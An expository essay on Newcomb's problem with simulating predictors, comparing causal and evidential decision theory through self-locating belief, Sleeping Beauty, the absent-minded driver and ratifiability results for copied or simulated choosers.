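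The credence of one half follows from Elga's argument in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that if you know your world contains two people in indistinguishable states of mind and that you are one of them, you should give equal credence to being each. In his example, Dr. Evil is safe in his battlestation on the moon when he reads a message from his enemies. It says that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself just as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr. Evil.

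To prove the equal split, Elga adds a coin toss. Researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate a sleeping man called Al whatever the result. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should still be 10%, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al. The controversial premise is that his credence should also be 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Together, these three premises imply that he should think himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

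Elga defends the controversial premise with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. He argues that waking up then gives Al no evidence about the coin. A sceptic could answer that this is true only if Al was equally likely to be either person to begin with, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. Even if the sceptic is right, the case for one box in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes holds unless the agent thinks it is at least a thousand times more likely to be real than simulated.

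### Why EDT's advantage for one box is almost twice CDT's

In a 2026 paper, Neal works through the case of a single simulation in more detail. All the payoffs below go to the real chooser, and "agent" means whichever chooser, real or simulated, is deliberating.

| | Agent is real, simulation takes one box | Agent is real, simulation takes both | Agent is the simulation, real agent takes one box | Agent is the simulation, real agent takes both |
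|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing fails here because taking both boxes is better in the first two columns but worse in the other two. To apply CDT, Neal averages the bottom row. The gain doesn't depend on what the other chooser does, so the agent needs only its credence in being real, which Neal puts at one half. The average gain from taking one box is then $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy.

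The expected payoffs vary with the agent's beliefs about the other chooser. An agent with no idea what the other chooser will do expects $750,250 from taking one box and $250,750 from taking both. An agent certain that the other chooser will take one box expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $500,500 from taking both. In each case, the expected payoff is $499,500 higher for taking one box.

EDT also uses what the agent's choice indicates about its counterpart. Let R be the probability that the two choose alike. If the agent takes one box, the four columns have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. If it takes both, they have probabilities (1 − R)/2, R/2, (1 − R)/2 and R/2. Weighting the payoffs accordingly gives

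V(one box) = 1,000,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)/2

V(both boxes) = 1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)/2

The difference is 999,000R, which approaches $999,000, twice CDT's figure, as the simulation becomes perfect. Neal explains that $499,500 is the benefit each time "you" take one box, and there are two of "you", so the total benefit if both take one box is 2 × $499,500. CDT counts only the effect of the agent's current choice, while EDT also counts the expected benefit of the other chooser doing the same.

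Splitting EDT's figure in two makes this clearer:

999,000R = 499,500 + (2R − 1) × 499,500

The first term is the causal effect of the agent's own choice. In the second term, 2R − 1 is how much more likely the counterpart is to take one box if the agent takes one than if the agent takes both, and $499,500 is what it is worth on average for the counterpart to take one box. When R = 0.5, the agent's choice is no evidence about the counterpart's, so the second term is zero and the two theories agree exactly.

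The two theories recommend the same choice at every R above zero, so, as Neal observes, we can't use a problem with a simulating predictor to tell which theory is right. Some people would call the extra $499,500 in EDT's calculation acausal influence, but the agent here has enough reason to take one box without it.

### A predictor that tosses a coin

Cooper and colleagues describe one way a predictor could be 75% accurate. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability ½ without simulating anyone. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, and a two-boxer with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Before the toss, a policy of one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

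An agent thinking about the boxes could be in any of three positions: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Under Elga's principle, the agent should split its credence in tails evenly between the last two, because they belong to the same possible world. The principle doesn't determine how likely tails is. Elga rejects the stronger claim that indistinguishable positions in different possible worlds always deserve equal credence. He considers it absurd because you would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat as that you are living the life you seem to be living.

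Philosophers know this difficulty from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal's 2006 paper describes following an earlier article by Elga. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. She knows all this in advance, but she can't tell what day it is when she wakes. What probability should she then give to heads?

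Halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no new information. Thirders say it is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Neal supports the thirders with a bet, offered at every awakening, that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. The bet looks bad if heads and tails are equally likely. But if she always takes it, she wins $4 after tails, because she bets twice, and loses $3 after heads, for an average profit of 50 cents per experiment.

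Beauty's second awakening corresponds to the simulation in Newcomb's problem. A halfer gives heads a credence of one half and divides the other half between the two tails positions. A thirder, in the general form that Cooper and colleagues use, gives each position a credence equal to the expected number of choosers in it divided by the expected total. The expected number of choosers in each of the three positions is one half, so each position gets a credence of one third.

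| | Real agent, heads | Real agent, tails | Simulation, tails | CDT's gain from taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $332,667 |

Credences of 1/4 and 1/3 are both far above 1 in 1,001, so both rules favour taking one box. The choice between the rules matters only when the prizes are closer in size.

Suppose the large prize is $2,500 and the small one is still $1,000. Before the toss, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,875 and that of two-boxing is $1,625, so one-boxing is the better policy by $250. A thirder who follows CDT expects to gain $2,500/3 − $2,000/3, or about $167, by taking one box. A halfer who follows CDT expects to lose $125 by taking one box, so takes both and ends up $250 worse off on average. In general, the halfer takes one box only if the large prize is more than three times the small one. The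 thirder does so if it is more than twice as large, which is also when one-boxing becomes the better policy.

The thirder's figures fit the same pattern as Neal's. The expected number of choosers is 1.5, and $332,667 × 1.5 is $499,000, the full difference between $750,000 and $251,000. With the smaller prize, $167 × 1.5 is $250. Thirding spreads the total benefit of a policy evenly over the occasions when someone carries it out, so the gain on each occasion always has the same sign as the total. This does not hold for the halfer's figures.

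*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a more general version of this result for Sleeping Beauty games in which the total payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each awakening. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about oneself, such as who one is or what time it is.) In these additive games, a causal reasoner who thirds maximises the payoff expected in advance. One who halves may not, because halfing gives too little weight to awakenings that come with many others. Newcomb's problem with a single simulation is additive because the simulation contributes $1,000,000 if it takes one box, and the real agent contributes $1,000 by taking both.

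Halfing also makes the choice depend on when the coin is tossed, which seems irrelevant. Neal mentions a predictor whose simulation is accurate but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the box wrongly. Suppose this predictor always simulates the agent, and the assistant then tosses the coin, follows the simulation's choice after tails and fills the box at random after heads. With prizes of $2,500 and $1,000, each policy earns the same as before. But there are now two choosers however the coin lands, so halfers and thirders both have credence one half that they are the simulation. Taking one box in the simulation raises the expected contents of the opaque box by $1,250, so the halfer now expects to gain $125 from one-boxing. A halfer who follows CDT would therefore take one box if the coin toss came after the simulation and both if it came before. This counts against combining halfing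 with CDT, although a committed halfer could blame CDT.

Thirding has awkward consequences too. Aaronson's 2013 essay adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious in a white room. After heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. After tails, she just wakes you. A thirder who wakes in a white room must give odds of a thousand to one on heads, only because heads would produce more copies. Many people find that absurd and insist on even odds. Now suppose that after heads 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. Aaronson points out that anyone who gave even odds in the first case, and then finds that their room is white, must be almost certain of tails, which many people find just as hard to accept.

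### What the calculation assumes

The case for one-boxing in this section relies on three assumptions. The first is that the predictor simulates the agent. If it uses a questionnaire instead, the agent can set c to zero, and two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000.

The second is that the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Neal concedes that this may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and a simulated agent would be wrong to believe that. He replies that enforcing this rule would make Newcomb's problem impossible with a nearly perfect predictor, since he thinks only simulation could make a predictor that accurate.

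The third is that the simulation, which will never spend any of the money itself, wants the real agent to get it. When a reader raised the possibility of living in a simulated world, Aaronson replied that even there your goal "by assumption" is to maximise the real agent's expected earnings. Neal's 2006 paper supposes that the simulation has sympathy for the real agent, or that the agent had always intended to give the winnings to a worthy charity.

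## How far does the result extend beyond one perfect simulation?

A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three. Deterministic simulations would all choose alike, and two of them would be a waste, so he supposes that the agent randomises. The real agent and each simulation take one box with the same probability p, using separate random numbers. The predictor fills the opaque box if at least two simulations take one box, which happens with probability

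q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real agent's expected payoff is therefore 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

Always one-boxing earns exactly $1,000,000, but the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes with a small probability d. The real agent then gains an extra $1,000d on average. It loses the million only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which happens with probability of about 3d², for an expected cost of about $3,000,000d². When d is tiny, this cost is much smaller than the gain. If p = 1 − d is the probability of one-boxing, the slope of the expected payoff is 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000. It reaches zero at p ≈ 0.99983, or one two-boxing in about 6,000 choices, where the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08.

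Neal admits that eight cents may seem "underwhelming", but he uses them to refute the idea that the real agent and its simulations are one person who must make the same choice everywhere. Such a person could not gain by letting one simulation differ from the others.

Now take the view of an agent at the boxes. Its credence that it is a simulation is 3/4. A simulation's choice changes the majority only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). CDT's gain from taking one box is therefore

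¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000 = 1,500,000p(1 − p) − 250

The gain from taking one box is also zero at p ≈ 0.99983, so an agent that expects its copies to randomise in this way has no reason to do anything else. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because if the other two simulations are certain to take one box, no single simulation can affect the forecast, and the gain from taking one box is −$250.

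The gain is also −$250 at p = 0. If the other simulations are certain to take both boxes, a lone one-boxer is outvoted and the opaque box stays empty. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable too, and it earns only $1,000. By Neal's own equation, the gain is zero again at a probability of about 0.00017, and below that point the agent has a causal reason to one-box even less. His claim that an agent considering a probability below 0.99983 would correct it upwards is therefore true only above about 0.00017.

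With one simulation, the gain from one-boxing was $499,500 whatever the other chooser did. With three, the right choice depends on what the agent expects its copies to do. An agent that knows it may be a simulation and makes no mistake in its causal reasoning can still end up with $1,000. In this case, that happens only if the agent is almost certain its copies will two-box, because an agent that thinks each copy has even a 1 in 5,000 chance of one-boxing expects to gain about $50 by one-boxing. In other problems, a much wider range of expectations leads to the worse outcome.

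### The absent-minded driver

The general theorem about such cases comes from an economics problem that has no predictor. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

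If he plans never to exit, he gets 1. If he plans always to exit, he gets 0. Tossing a coin at each exit does better, at 1.25. In general, if he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

When the driver reaches an exit, he has to consider which one it might be. Piccione and Rubinstein's rule for his credences is equivalent to thirding. A driver who continues two-thirds of the time reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so his credence in being at the first is 0.6. If he now chooses a new probability of continuing, for this exit and any still ahead, he finds that one-third is better than two-thirds. He would therefore abandon his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

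The conflict disappears if he treats the driver at each exit as a separate self and asks only what this one should do while the other keeps to the plan. Leaving the highway now has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, because leaving is worth 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first. Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first, it is worth 2, the average for a driver who reaches the second exit and follows the plan there. The expected value of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he gains nothing by deviating.

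Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if all the choosers whose acts matter are exact copies of the agent and cannot tell their positions apart, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding. Jessica Taylor proved the theorem again in 2016, for agents with no memory of their earlier choices. The theorem applies to a predictor that runs perfect simulations, because a simulation and the real agent are in the same situation as the driver at his two exits.

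The absent-minded driver also helps to explain Neal's eight cents. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat Isbell's 1957 proof that randomising can beat every deterministic strategy only if the decision-maker may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart.

### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The proof compares a small change of policy with a change in a single act. Suppose each copy of the agent becomes more likely, by a tiny amount ε, to take one box. The chance that this changes what two copies do is of order ε², which is negligible. The effect on the expected payoff is then a sum over the positions a chooser could be in. Each position contributes the product of ε, the expected number of choosers in that position, and what a chooser there would gain by switching to one box while all the others keep to the policy.

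CDT with thirding uses almost the same sum. It also weights the gain in each position by the expected number of choosers there, but it divides by the expected total, since credences have to add up to one. Therefore

slope of the expected payoff = expected number of choosers × CDT's gain from switching

In Neal's example there are always four choosers, and the slope of the expected payoff is four times the gain. The driver's expected payoff has a slope of 4 − 6p, and he reaches 1 + p exits on average, so his gain from continuing is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

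At the best policy, no small change raises the expected payoff. The gain CDT calculates from a single deviation always has the same sign as the slope of the expected payoff, so CDT doesn't favor any single deviation from that policy. Halfers weight the positions differently, so for them the signs need not match.

The converse of the theorem is false, because the slope of the expected payoff at a policy shows only the effect of small changes to that policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that the ratifiable policies are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the expected payoff. These are the points that pass the standard test in optimisation for whether a small permitted change would bring an improvement. The global maximum passes this test, but so do lower local maxima and any minimum where the slope is zero. In Neal's problem, always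 two-boxing is a lower local maximum, worth $1,000. One-boxing with probability 0.00017 is a minimum, worth $999.92, and is the worst policy the agent could have. One-boxing with probability 0.99983 is the global maximum.

### Twins who only partly match

In many Newcomb-type problems, the other party is not an exact copy of the agent. The theorem then applies only if simulations of the agent can reproduce the other party's dependence function. Cooper and colleagues investigate when this is possible. They call any part of the world that responds to the agent's policy a dependant.

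Their main example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either cooperate, by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora also takes sleeping medication that stops her from forming memories, so she wakes and faces the choice twice. If she defects either time, she incriminates Dorothea.

| Dorothea's payoff | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
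|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and it is worth 3 to her if Theodora cooperates both times. The twins reason alike, so Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora is the more indecisive of the two. As p goes from 0 to 1, F(p) rises only from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea's expected payoff is

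2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

A simple mechanism reproduces the seemingly arbitrary formula for F. Each time Theodora wakes, she runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she does what the majority of them did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. The majority cooperates with the same probability q as in Neal's example, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)q, which equals F(p).

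There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is in a simulation. If she is, her cooperation tips the majority with probability 2p(1 − p). Tipping it makes Theodora more likely to cooperate on this occasion, by 2/3. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. Multiplying these figures gives 4F(p)p(1 − p). CDT's gain from cooperating is therefore

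(6/7) × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

This is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, and negative at p = 0 and p = 1.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Theodora's, on each occasion | Dorothea's expected payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest possible) | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 (the highest possible) | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | No |

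The best policy is ratifiable, so Dorothea can cooperate 88% of the time without seeing a causal reason to stop. But the worst policy is also ratifiable, and so is always defecting, because a single simulation can't change a unanimous majority.

The figure of 6/7 depends on the model. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it, Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise to 8/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that such details never affect which policies are ratifiable. Any set of simulations that reproduces the dependence function also reproduces the expected payoff of each policy, and therefore the slope of that payoff.

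### Which dependence functions can simulations reproduce?

A dependant that sees only what its simulations choose can reproduce a dependence function exactly if, and only if, the function is a polynomial that we can write with no negative coefficients. When there are just two acts, this means writing the dependant's probability of each act as a sum of terms in p and 1 − p, none of them with a minus sign. Theodora's function passes:

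F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

The condition arises because the probability of each possible sequence of simulated choices is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. The dependant responds to each sequence by cooperating with some nonnegative probability.

Simulation can't reproduce some simple functions. Suppose a twin cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. She is certain to defect if the agent is certain to defect, and certain to cooperate if the agent tosses a fair coin. If she worked by simulation, she would have to defect whenever all her simulations defected. But however many simulations of a coin-tosser she runs, they will sometimes all defect, so she can't be certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with two acts, a nonconstant polynomial works unless it reaches 0 or 1 at some p strictly between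 0 and 1.

Other dependence functions are not polynomials. In a different version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes medication that, with probability 0.2, confuses her and makes her choose at random. If she would otherwise have cooperated with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), so she cooperates on both with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's expected payoff is then 2.1 + 0.8p, so she does best by always aiming to cooperate.

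A large number of simulations can approximate a square root, though no finite number yields it exactly. If Theodora runs N simulations each time and puts the fraction that cooperate into her formula in place of p, her behaviour approaches the true dependence function as N grows. Cooper and colleagues prove that such approximations exist if and only if the dependence function is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. They also prove that the best policies in the approximate problems approach those in the original. In the medicated twins' case, CDT's gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1). With enough simulations, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

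This is weaker support than an exact model gives. As N grows, Dorothea becomes practically certain that she is one of Theodora's simulations, while the influence of each simulation shrinks towards zero. The approximations can also be misleading. In a simple one-choice problem, Cooper and colleagues add tiny wiggles to them, which hardly alter the function's values but create many new points where its slope is zero, all of them ratifiable. With enough wiggles, any policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some series of approximations. The best policies differ from the rest because every series of approximations has ratifiable policies that approach them.

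Cooper and colleagues therefore offer a less demanding method. A causal reasoner only needs to know how the other party would respond to small departures from the policy the reasoner expects to follow. A model can capture just those responses, using different simulations for different expected policies. Such a local model exists exactly where the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope.

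In the case of the medicated twins, if Dorothea expects always to cooperate, one simulation on each of Theodora's two occasions is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability about 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and about 0.53 if it defects. Dorothea's credence is 1/3 that she is herself and 2/3 that she is a simulation. By cooperating, she gains 1.2 if she is a simulation and loses 1.6 if she is herself. On average she gains about 0.27, so always cooperating is ratifiable. The drawback of the method is that Theodora's choice of simulations now depends on Dorothea's policy without Dorothea causing it.

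### Thirding without simulations

It is also possible to leave the simulations out and keep only the credences. Cooper and colleagues call their rule for this Generalised Generalised Thirding. Suppose that the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some act. The dependant's policy shifts in response, towards some target and at some multiple of the agent's rate. That multiple is the dependant's weight. Where ordinary thirding counts copies, the new rule counts occasions on which the dependant acts, and multiplies by the weight:

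credence in being a dependant ∝ its weight × the expected number of times it acts

An agent that thinks it may be the dependant also thinks that its own act would send the dependant to the corresponding target. If the agent's policy doesn't affect a dependant, that dependant's weight can be zero, and the agent needn't suspect that it is that dependant.

In the medicated twins' case, a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora works. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being on Theodora's side is 4/4.8, or 5/6. Her gain from cooperating is 1/6. With any differentiable dependence function, the ratifiable policies are again exactly those that no small change improves to first order, and the best policy is among them.

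Whenever a simulation model exists, its numbers of simulations can serve as the weights, and the two methods give identical beliefs. The methods still differ. Cooper and colleagues describe a dependence function for which a weight of 2 is enough at one policy, but every local model there needs more than two simulations on average.

These credences aren't unique, which limits what can be read into them. Dorothea's credence in being on Theodora's side is 2/3 by one calculation and 5/6 by another, for the same problem and policy. It reflects the slope of a function and a modeller's choice of weights, whereas the agent's credence reflects how many choosers there are when a predictor really runs one simulation.

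### A predictor that notices the smallest chance

If the dependence function has jumps, the approach can fail. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if it forecast that the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. The agent values drinking safe wine at 1, drinking poisoned wine at −100 and not drinking at 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

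Suppose the agent expects never to drink. If it is in the predictor's place, its act makes no difference, because nobody is going to drink the wine. If it has the bottle, the wine is safe, and drinking it is worth 1 more than leaving it. So CDT recommends drinking, however small the agent's credence that it has the bottle, which means that never drinking is not ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating beliefs can avoid this if it meets two conditions. The first is that an agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and believes that choosing an act in the copy's situation makes the copy more likely to perform it. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that can't arise under its policy. Both conditions are hard to give up. An agent that violated the second might refuse the wine for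 fear of poison that it knows isn't there.

A predictor running simulations would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking, which is why no set of simulations approximates the predictor in this case. But a predictor that reads the agent's code could find such a chance directly, and the ambitious claim was about every Newcomb-type problem, including those with code-reading predictors.

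Even small jumps cause trouble. A dependant that rounds the agent's probability down to the nearest hundredth or thousandth is nearly an exact copy. Yet Cooper and colleagues construct problems with such a dependant in which a theory could make the best policy ratifiable for all possible payoffs only by making every randomised policy ratifiable.

### When the copies share a coin

The theorems also assume that each copy randomises independently. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters by adapting the Adversarial Offer, a trap for causal decision theorists from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

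Whichever box he buys holds $3 with probability 0.25, so buying loses him 25 cents on average. A causal decision theorist buys anyway because he can't affect the contents. The seller predicted that he would buy at most one box, so at least one of the two holds $3 with probability one half or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box.

In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction and then, the day before the sale, offers to let him cancel the sale for 20 cents. He knows that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has lost money for certain, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

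Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict. They argue that giving him one wouldn't rescue CDT in its usual form, because it never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying one of the boxes outright. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him toss a coin.

In the variant by Cooper and colleagues, the prediction comes from one simulation of the buyer. If the simulation buys a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the simulation buys neither, the predictor puts the money in a random box. When the simulation and the real buyer can toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which makes 50 cents on average. For a causal reasoner who uses thirding, this is the only ratifiable policy.

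Suppose that the coins always match, as they might if the buyer is a program and the predictor can copy its random numbers. A buyer who buys a box then always gets the empty one, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But if he expects to buy nothing, he expects the simulation to do the same, and so thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3. If he also thinks he might be the real buyer, he prefers to buy one. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable, and Cooper and colleagues find that no other belief about how the copies choose would lead him to buy nothing.

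They use another variant to explain why their simulations reveal only acts. This predictor runs four simulations. It follows the earlier rule if all four do the same thing, and otherwise fills neither box. The best policy buys a box about 4.6% of the time, picks the same box for about 79% of those purchases, and earns roughly a cent. This policy is ratifiable if the agent thinks it may be one of the four simulations. But it might seem more natural for the agent to think that a predictor running its code would see its whole policy and apply the dependence function to that policy. The agent would then do better to switch from whichever box it favours to the other, both as the simulation and as the real buyer, so no lopsided policy is ratifiable, including the best one.

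### Choosing among ratifiable policies

Even when all the assumptions hold, Dorothea has three ratifiable policies, and the theorems don't determine which one she should expect herself to follow. Cooper and colleagues state that they want beliefs that justify good policies, and they do not offer a procedure for finding such a policy.

The natural remedy is to pick the ratifiable policy with the highest ex ante payoff. Under these assumptions, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable, so it is also the best ratifiable policy. To find it, the agent compares whole policies, with all its copies changing together. Self-locating beliefs and causal reasoning are used only to check ratifiability, and the optimal policy always passes, so they don't affect which policy the agent selects.

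A causal decision theorist can reply that anyone choosing alongside others needs some expectation about what they will do, and that CDT was never meant to supply it. Two friends who want to meet, and who both prefer the same one of two cafés, also have more than one stable arrangement. If each goes to the better café because they expect the other to be there, both are still reasoning causally. An agent and its copies have the same interests and think alike, so they should find it even easier to expect one another to make the choice that is best for them all.

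I think this reply better explains how the agent can stay at the good policy than how it gets there. Suppose Dorothea expects to defect, and expects her simulations to defect too. She can see that they would all do better by cooperating 88% of the time, but no choice she makes on her own would bring that about. To change her mind for this reason, she has to treat her conclusion as settling theirs, which is the kind of reasoning the simulation argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

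An agent that planned ahead is better off than one that first hears of the problem when it is looking at the boxes and so has no plan to keep. The absent-minded driver chooses his policy in the bar, and on the road he only needs a reason to stick to it. The theorem provides that reason by showing that he can carry out the best plan without binding himself to it or resisting any temptation. This removes the time-inconsistency that Robin Hanson saw in Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor works by simulation and the agent had a plan.

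Such an agent could start from a rough guess about its own behaviour and keep adjusting it towards whichever act currently looks better. In the twins' problem, Dorothea's probability of cooperating would rise to 0.88 if it started above 0.36, and fall to zero if it started below. In Neal's problem, the agent would end up two-boxing only if its initial probability of one-boxing was below 0.00017. This procedure doesn't use ex ante payoffs, so the agent is reasoning at the moment of choice. It avoids the worst policy in both problems, because any small change in the guess leads away from that policy, but whether it finds the best one depends on the initial guess.

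There is also no known shortcut for finding the best policy in general. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), solving a problem with forgetful or copied choosers is equivalent to maximising a polynomial. Telling whether some strategy reaches a target payoff or all of them fall short by a fixed margin is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Optimisation algorithms are better suited to finding policies that are ratifiable for a causal reasoner, because they can stop at any peak of the polynomial, not only the highest. But *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that finding the best ratifiable policy is NP-hard, so it is no easier than finding the best policy outright.

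## Must an accurate predictor simulate the person it predicts?

The case for one-boxing by ordinary causation would cover Newcomb's original problem if no predictor could be accurate without running a copy of the agent. Aaronson argued in a 2005 post that accurate prediction does require such a copy. He imagines someone at the boxes who remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who disapproved of hiding candy bars under the bed. On a whim, this person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A predictor would have to foresee the memory, the whim and the count to foresee the choice.

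Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict a person's choice can also predict everything else about that person, because the choice could be based on any memory or feeling. He calls the task "you-complete", after NP-complete problems, where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. He adds that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. On this view, a reliable predictor would contain another copy of the person.

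In the comments, a reader signing as Wolfgang doubted that prediction requires complete emulation. Aaronson replied that he was *defining* a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. That definition makes the requirement true but leaves open whether anything inside the predictor deliberates. Wolfgang then pointed out that the predictor has to foresee only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson compared this to the halting problem: a method that could determine whether any program will ever stop could also determine whether it will ever enter a particular state.

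The comparison also suggests a weakness in his argument. The halting problem is unsolvable only if we demand one method that works for every program, and many programs obviously stop. The you-complete argument likewise applies to a predictor that would be right about every possible chooser, including people who count the letters in their childhood memories. To have an excellent record, a predictor only has to be right about the people it meets. Another reader, Cheshire Cat, objected that people can't base a choice on just any aspect of their experience, because their computing power is limited. Cheshire Cat accepted that a simulating predictor could give people a reason to one-box without violating the laws of physics, but doubted that a predictor had to be that powerful.

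Aaronson answered that the predictor must foresee the choice and anything else the choice might depend on. How much of a person the predictor must reproduce then depends on how that person chooses. Wolfgang joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether people knew and accepted it.

### Predicting people by category

Neal (2026) argues that a moderately accurate predictor doesn't need to simulate the person it predicts, and that people facing one should take both boxes. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, which makes one-boxing the better choice even for a causal reasoner.

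His moderately accurate predictor sorts people into categories. It might record whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts give 16 categories. The predictor knows how common each category is and what share of its members take one box. The facts don't have to influence the choice. Height, for instance, might help only because it is a clue to someone's sex.

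In one of Neal's invented examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants it to be equally accurate about both, so it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, so one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000.

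A predictor may reach 94% accuracy by knowing only which of two categories each person belongs to. Suppose that 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and that everyone outside it takes both. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for about 94% of that category, chosen at random, and two-boxing for everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it puts the million in the box for about 38 of the 40 one-boxers and about 56 of the 960 two-boxers. It predicts about 94% of each group correctly, although more two-boxers than one-boxers get the million.

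The predictor can't collect its data by asking people what they would do, because their answers may not match their behaviour when real money is at stake. Neal suggests that it instead stage fake Newcomb problems and lie about its past accuracy. If the resulting data don't allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries again with a lower figure until the data support the claim.

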